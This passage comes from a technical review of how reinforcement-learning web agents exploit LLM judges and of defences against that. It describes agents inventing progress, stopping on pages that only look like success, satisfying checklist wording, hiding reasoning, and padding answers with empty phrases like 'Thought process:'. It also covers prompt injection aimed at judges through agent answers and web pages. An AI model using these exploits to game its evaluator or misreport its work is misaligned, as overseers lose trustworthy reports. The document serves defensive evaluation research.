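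Rewriting trajectories to include invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27 points and reversed 42% of its correct failure verdicts. Making the tone more confident, without adding claims, typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points. Judges with similar F1 scores on the original trajectories differed a lot in how easily the rewriting misled them, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against.

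Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate also rose, by 7.8 points, when the reasoning contained excuses about website problems that never occurred. This adds to the risk, noted earlier, of giving full credit for blocked attempts.

Another model rewrote these trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would learn to write this way. In a smaller test, the researchers instructed one agent to describe its problems plainly and another to play them down. The two had almost the same real success rate on 50 web tasks, but the judges overestimated the second agent's success by 20 to 23 points.

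### Pages that look like success

An agent can also stop on a page that looks like the result of a finished task. In the cable task, a product page might show "Added to cart" even though the server rejected the request. A judge that reads only the last page would mark the attempt as successful, and the policy would learn to stop there instead of opening the cart.

URL checks have a similar weakness. If a program counts an order as placed whenever the browser reaches the confirmation page, the agent can open that page directly without placing an order. Hu and colleagues consider URLs, DOM changes and form states easier to audit than general preferences, but they don't assume that agents can't game rewards based on them.

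### Satisfying the checklist's wording

Suppose a checklist for the cable task includes "compare the prices of several cables". The agent can open three product pages and then buy any cable. The judge would still be correct to tick the item, because it describes an activity rather than the result the user wanted.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this problem on medical questions. Three strong language models compared responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had improved what the rubric covered and apparently worsened the rest, although the judgments made without the rubric could reflect the language models' own biases.

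An agent's explanations can also shift towards wording that a judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that review contracts and code, in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise a judge's score. In one case, the new prompt made the agent use the judge's favoured terms in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

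### Text addressed to the evaluator

A judge receives its instructions and evidence as one stream of text, so evidence worded like an instruction can affect the verdict, which is a form of prompt injection. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found this weakness in WebArena. When WebArena uses a language model to compare answers, it inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends. An answer worded as grading guidance can therefore change the result.

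Text that influences the judge can also come from the website. A product description or customer review might contain instructions aimed at any model that reads the page. If these instructions made the judge more lenient, the policy could learn to visit pages that contain them.

There is little evidence on how often text injected into a web page would mislead a judge. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took 100 injected texts from real web pages and tested whether models followed them while summarising the page, but it didn't test judges or complete web agents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injected text, instructs its own judge to treat the page, the goal and the answer as untrusted evidence that can't change the rubric. This is a sensible precaution, but a model can fail to follow that instruction, so developers still need to test the judge on pages that contain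 injected text.

### When empty phrases earned rewards

An extreme case of a policy exploiting a judge comes from question answering. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. The judge had the reference answer in its prompt, so a clear success criterion didn't prevent the exploit.

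The team then tested ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on other judges. On one multi-subject question set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. These are older models, and a web judge that reads screenshots would probably reject a blank attempt. The result matters mainly because the attack emerged from ordinary training without anyone designing it.

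Developers who tune a judge can make a similar mistake. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality until it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers on 80% of a 15-directory subset. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with the reference scores on 51.9% of the full suite of 54 directories. Part of this drop may come from the reference scores themselves, because people scored only the 15 directories and a model scored the other 39. The 80% figure is also uncertain, since with 15 examples its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. The comparison is still a good reason to report a judge's accuracy only on examples that nobody used to tune it.

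### Warning signs

The clearest sign that an agent is exploiting an evaluator's errors is that the evaluator's score keeps rising while the agent's success, as checked by people or against a database, doesn't. A web example is OpenWebRL's training with an unprepared 8B judge, described earlier.

Shorter trajectories are a weaker sign of exploitation. Responses collapsed in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but successful training also shortens attempts, as it did for OpenWebRL. A fall in length is therefore a reason to read a sample of attempts. They may be shorter because agents reach the cart in fewer clicks, which is fine, or because agents no longer open the cart at all, which is a problem.

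Uniform closing phrases also need careful interpretation, since a good agent may report every success in the same words. A more informative measure is how often a phrase appears in attempts that the judge passed but a person failed. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as having started only when both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature were growing. A web-agent developer doesn't have a clean score for every attempt, but can estimate the gap from a checked sample.

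Impossible tasks are another way to test a judge. If a shop sells no black cables, any attempt to buy one that the judge counts as a purchase is a false positive, and nobody has to inspect the cart. Wahi recommends planting such tasks after one exposed a leak in a contract suite. Agents had scored 47 out of 47, including the impossible task, because they could read stored answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%.

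### Hiding the agent's claims and voting

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences while training agents to use desktop software, including the Chrome browser. The first removed the agent's written responses from the judge's input. The second required four verdicts from the same judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to be unanimous. The table shows the judge's precision and recall on hand-labelled attempts, and the agent's success rate after training on the judge's rewards.

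| What the judge receives | Verdicts | Precision | Recall | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots | Four, unanimous | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Both changes made the judge miss more successes, yet the agent improved. This supports the view that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives. But each change raised the success rate by only 1.6 points, and on the full benchmark, repeated tests of the same agent had a standard deviation of about one point.

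The published rates are consistent with a sample containing 47 successes. If so, voting cut false positives from 25 to 15, but also cut correctly passed attempts from 29 to 24. If the judge's errors had been independent across votes and it passed no more than half of the failures, three more votes would have left only about three false positives. The judge must therefore repeat most of the remaining errors when it votes again on the same attempt.

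A policy can exploit these repeated errors. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting didn't reliably protect against empty phrases. In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positives by 93% in relative terms with four votes, and still by about 84% with 32. Four votes would also raise the judging cost of an OpenWebRL run from $545 to about $2,200, although requiring a unanimous vote can cost less because judging can stop at the first "failure".

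Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge removes false claims but also useful context. In *Gaming the Judge*, hiding it lowered recall by up to 13 points. Warning a GPT-4o judge not to trust the reasoning cut the effect of made-up claims of progress from 27 points to 18. When the user asked a question, a developer can hide the reasoning but not the final answer, which the judge has to check.

### Retraining the evaluator

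A developer can add the policy's successful tricks to the evaluator's training data, labelled as failures. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini begin 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They then trained a 7B judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. On a general reasoning test, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a judge trained without the additions. It still agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.90 on 500 answers).

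The equivalent for the cable task would be attempts in which the agent confidently reports success but leaves the cart empty. Simulated shops could label these attempts from their databases.

Retraining the evaluator once is unlikely to be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and in all four the policy exploited another. The evaluator therefore needs new examples from the current policy as training continues. Each new version also changes what a given score means, so the developer should rescore a fixed set of old attempts before comparing reward curves.

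### Evidence gathered by the agent

*SmartSnap* (2025) requires the agent to prove that it succeeded. When it finishes, the agent selects a few of its actions and the screens that followed them, and a judge receives only these. The agent can't edit this evidence, but it can take extra steps to produce better evidence. In the cable task, it could open the cart page after clicking "Add to Cart". The judge, DeepSeek-R1, counts anything the evidence doesn't show as not having happened. Two of its three verdicts must be positive for the attempt to pass.

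The experiments used Android apps, not websites. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 10.1% of 138 test tasks before training, 26.8% after imitating examples that included evidence, and 36.2% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 30.2% after imitation to 30.4%. A language model scored the tests. The experiments didn't compare this method with reinforcement learning that used a judge reading whole trajectories, so the gains can't be credited to the evidence alone.

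The agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task, so judging takes little compute. But an agent that chooses the evidence can also leave things out. It could submit the product page and the "Added to cart" message but not the cart page, which lists the warranty. The judge's strict rule doesn't help, because the judge would treat a warranty missing from the evidence as never added. For a requirement such as "nothing else", the developer should require the cart page as evidence.

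### Checks outside the reward

On simulated sites and cooperating live ones, a developer can check a sample of the judge's verdicts against the database. The sample should come from attempts the judge passed, because training reinforces those. If 20 of 200 sampled attempts actually failed, the 95% interval for the share of false successes is about 7% to 15%. An exploit that appears in 1% of passed attempts would be absent from a sample of 200 about 13% of the time, so the checks need repeating to catch new exploits. Mistakes in the database test also carry over to these checks.

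If no database is available, a second evaluator can provide the comparison. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which isn't about web agents, tests the policy every 20 training steps on tasks outside the training set. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses. The researchers track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects, as well as the difference between the two judges' scores. A judge from another family is less likely to repeat the training judge's errors, but both might still accept the same false report about the cable.

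A run of 180 steps would need nine such tests. At 300 web tasks per test, both judges would have to score 2,700 additional attempts, beyond the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL run. The reward must exclude the second judge's scores, or the policy will start learning to exploit that judge's errors too. Even using those scores only to choose the best checkpoint favours checkpoints that happen to benefit from the second judge's errors, so the final test needs human labels or an evaluator not used in the run.
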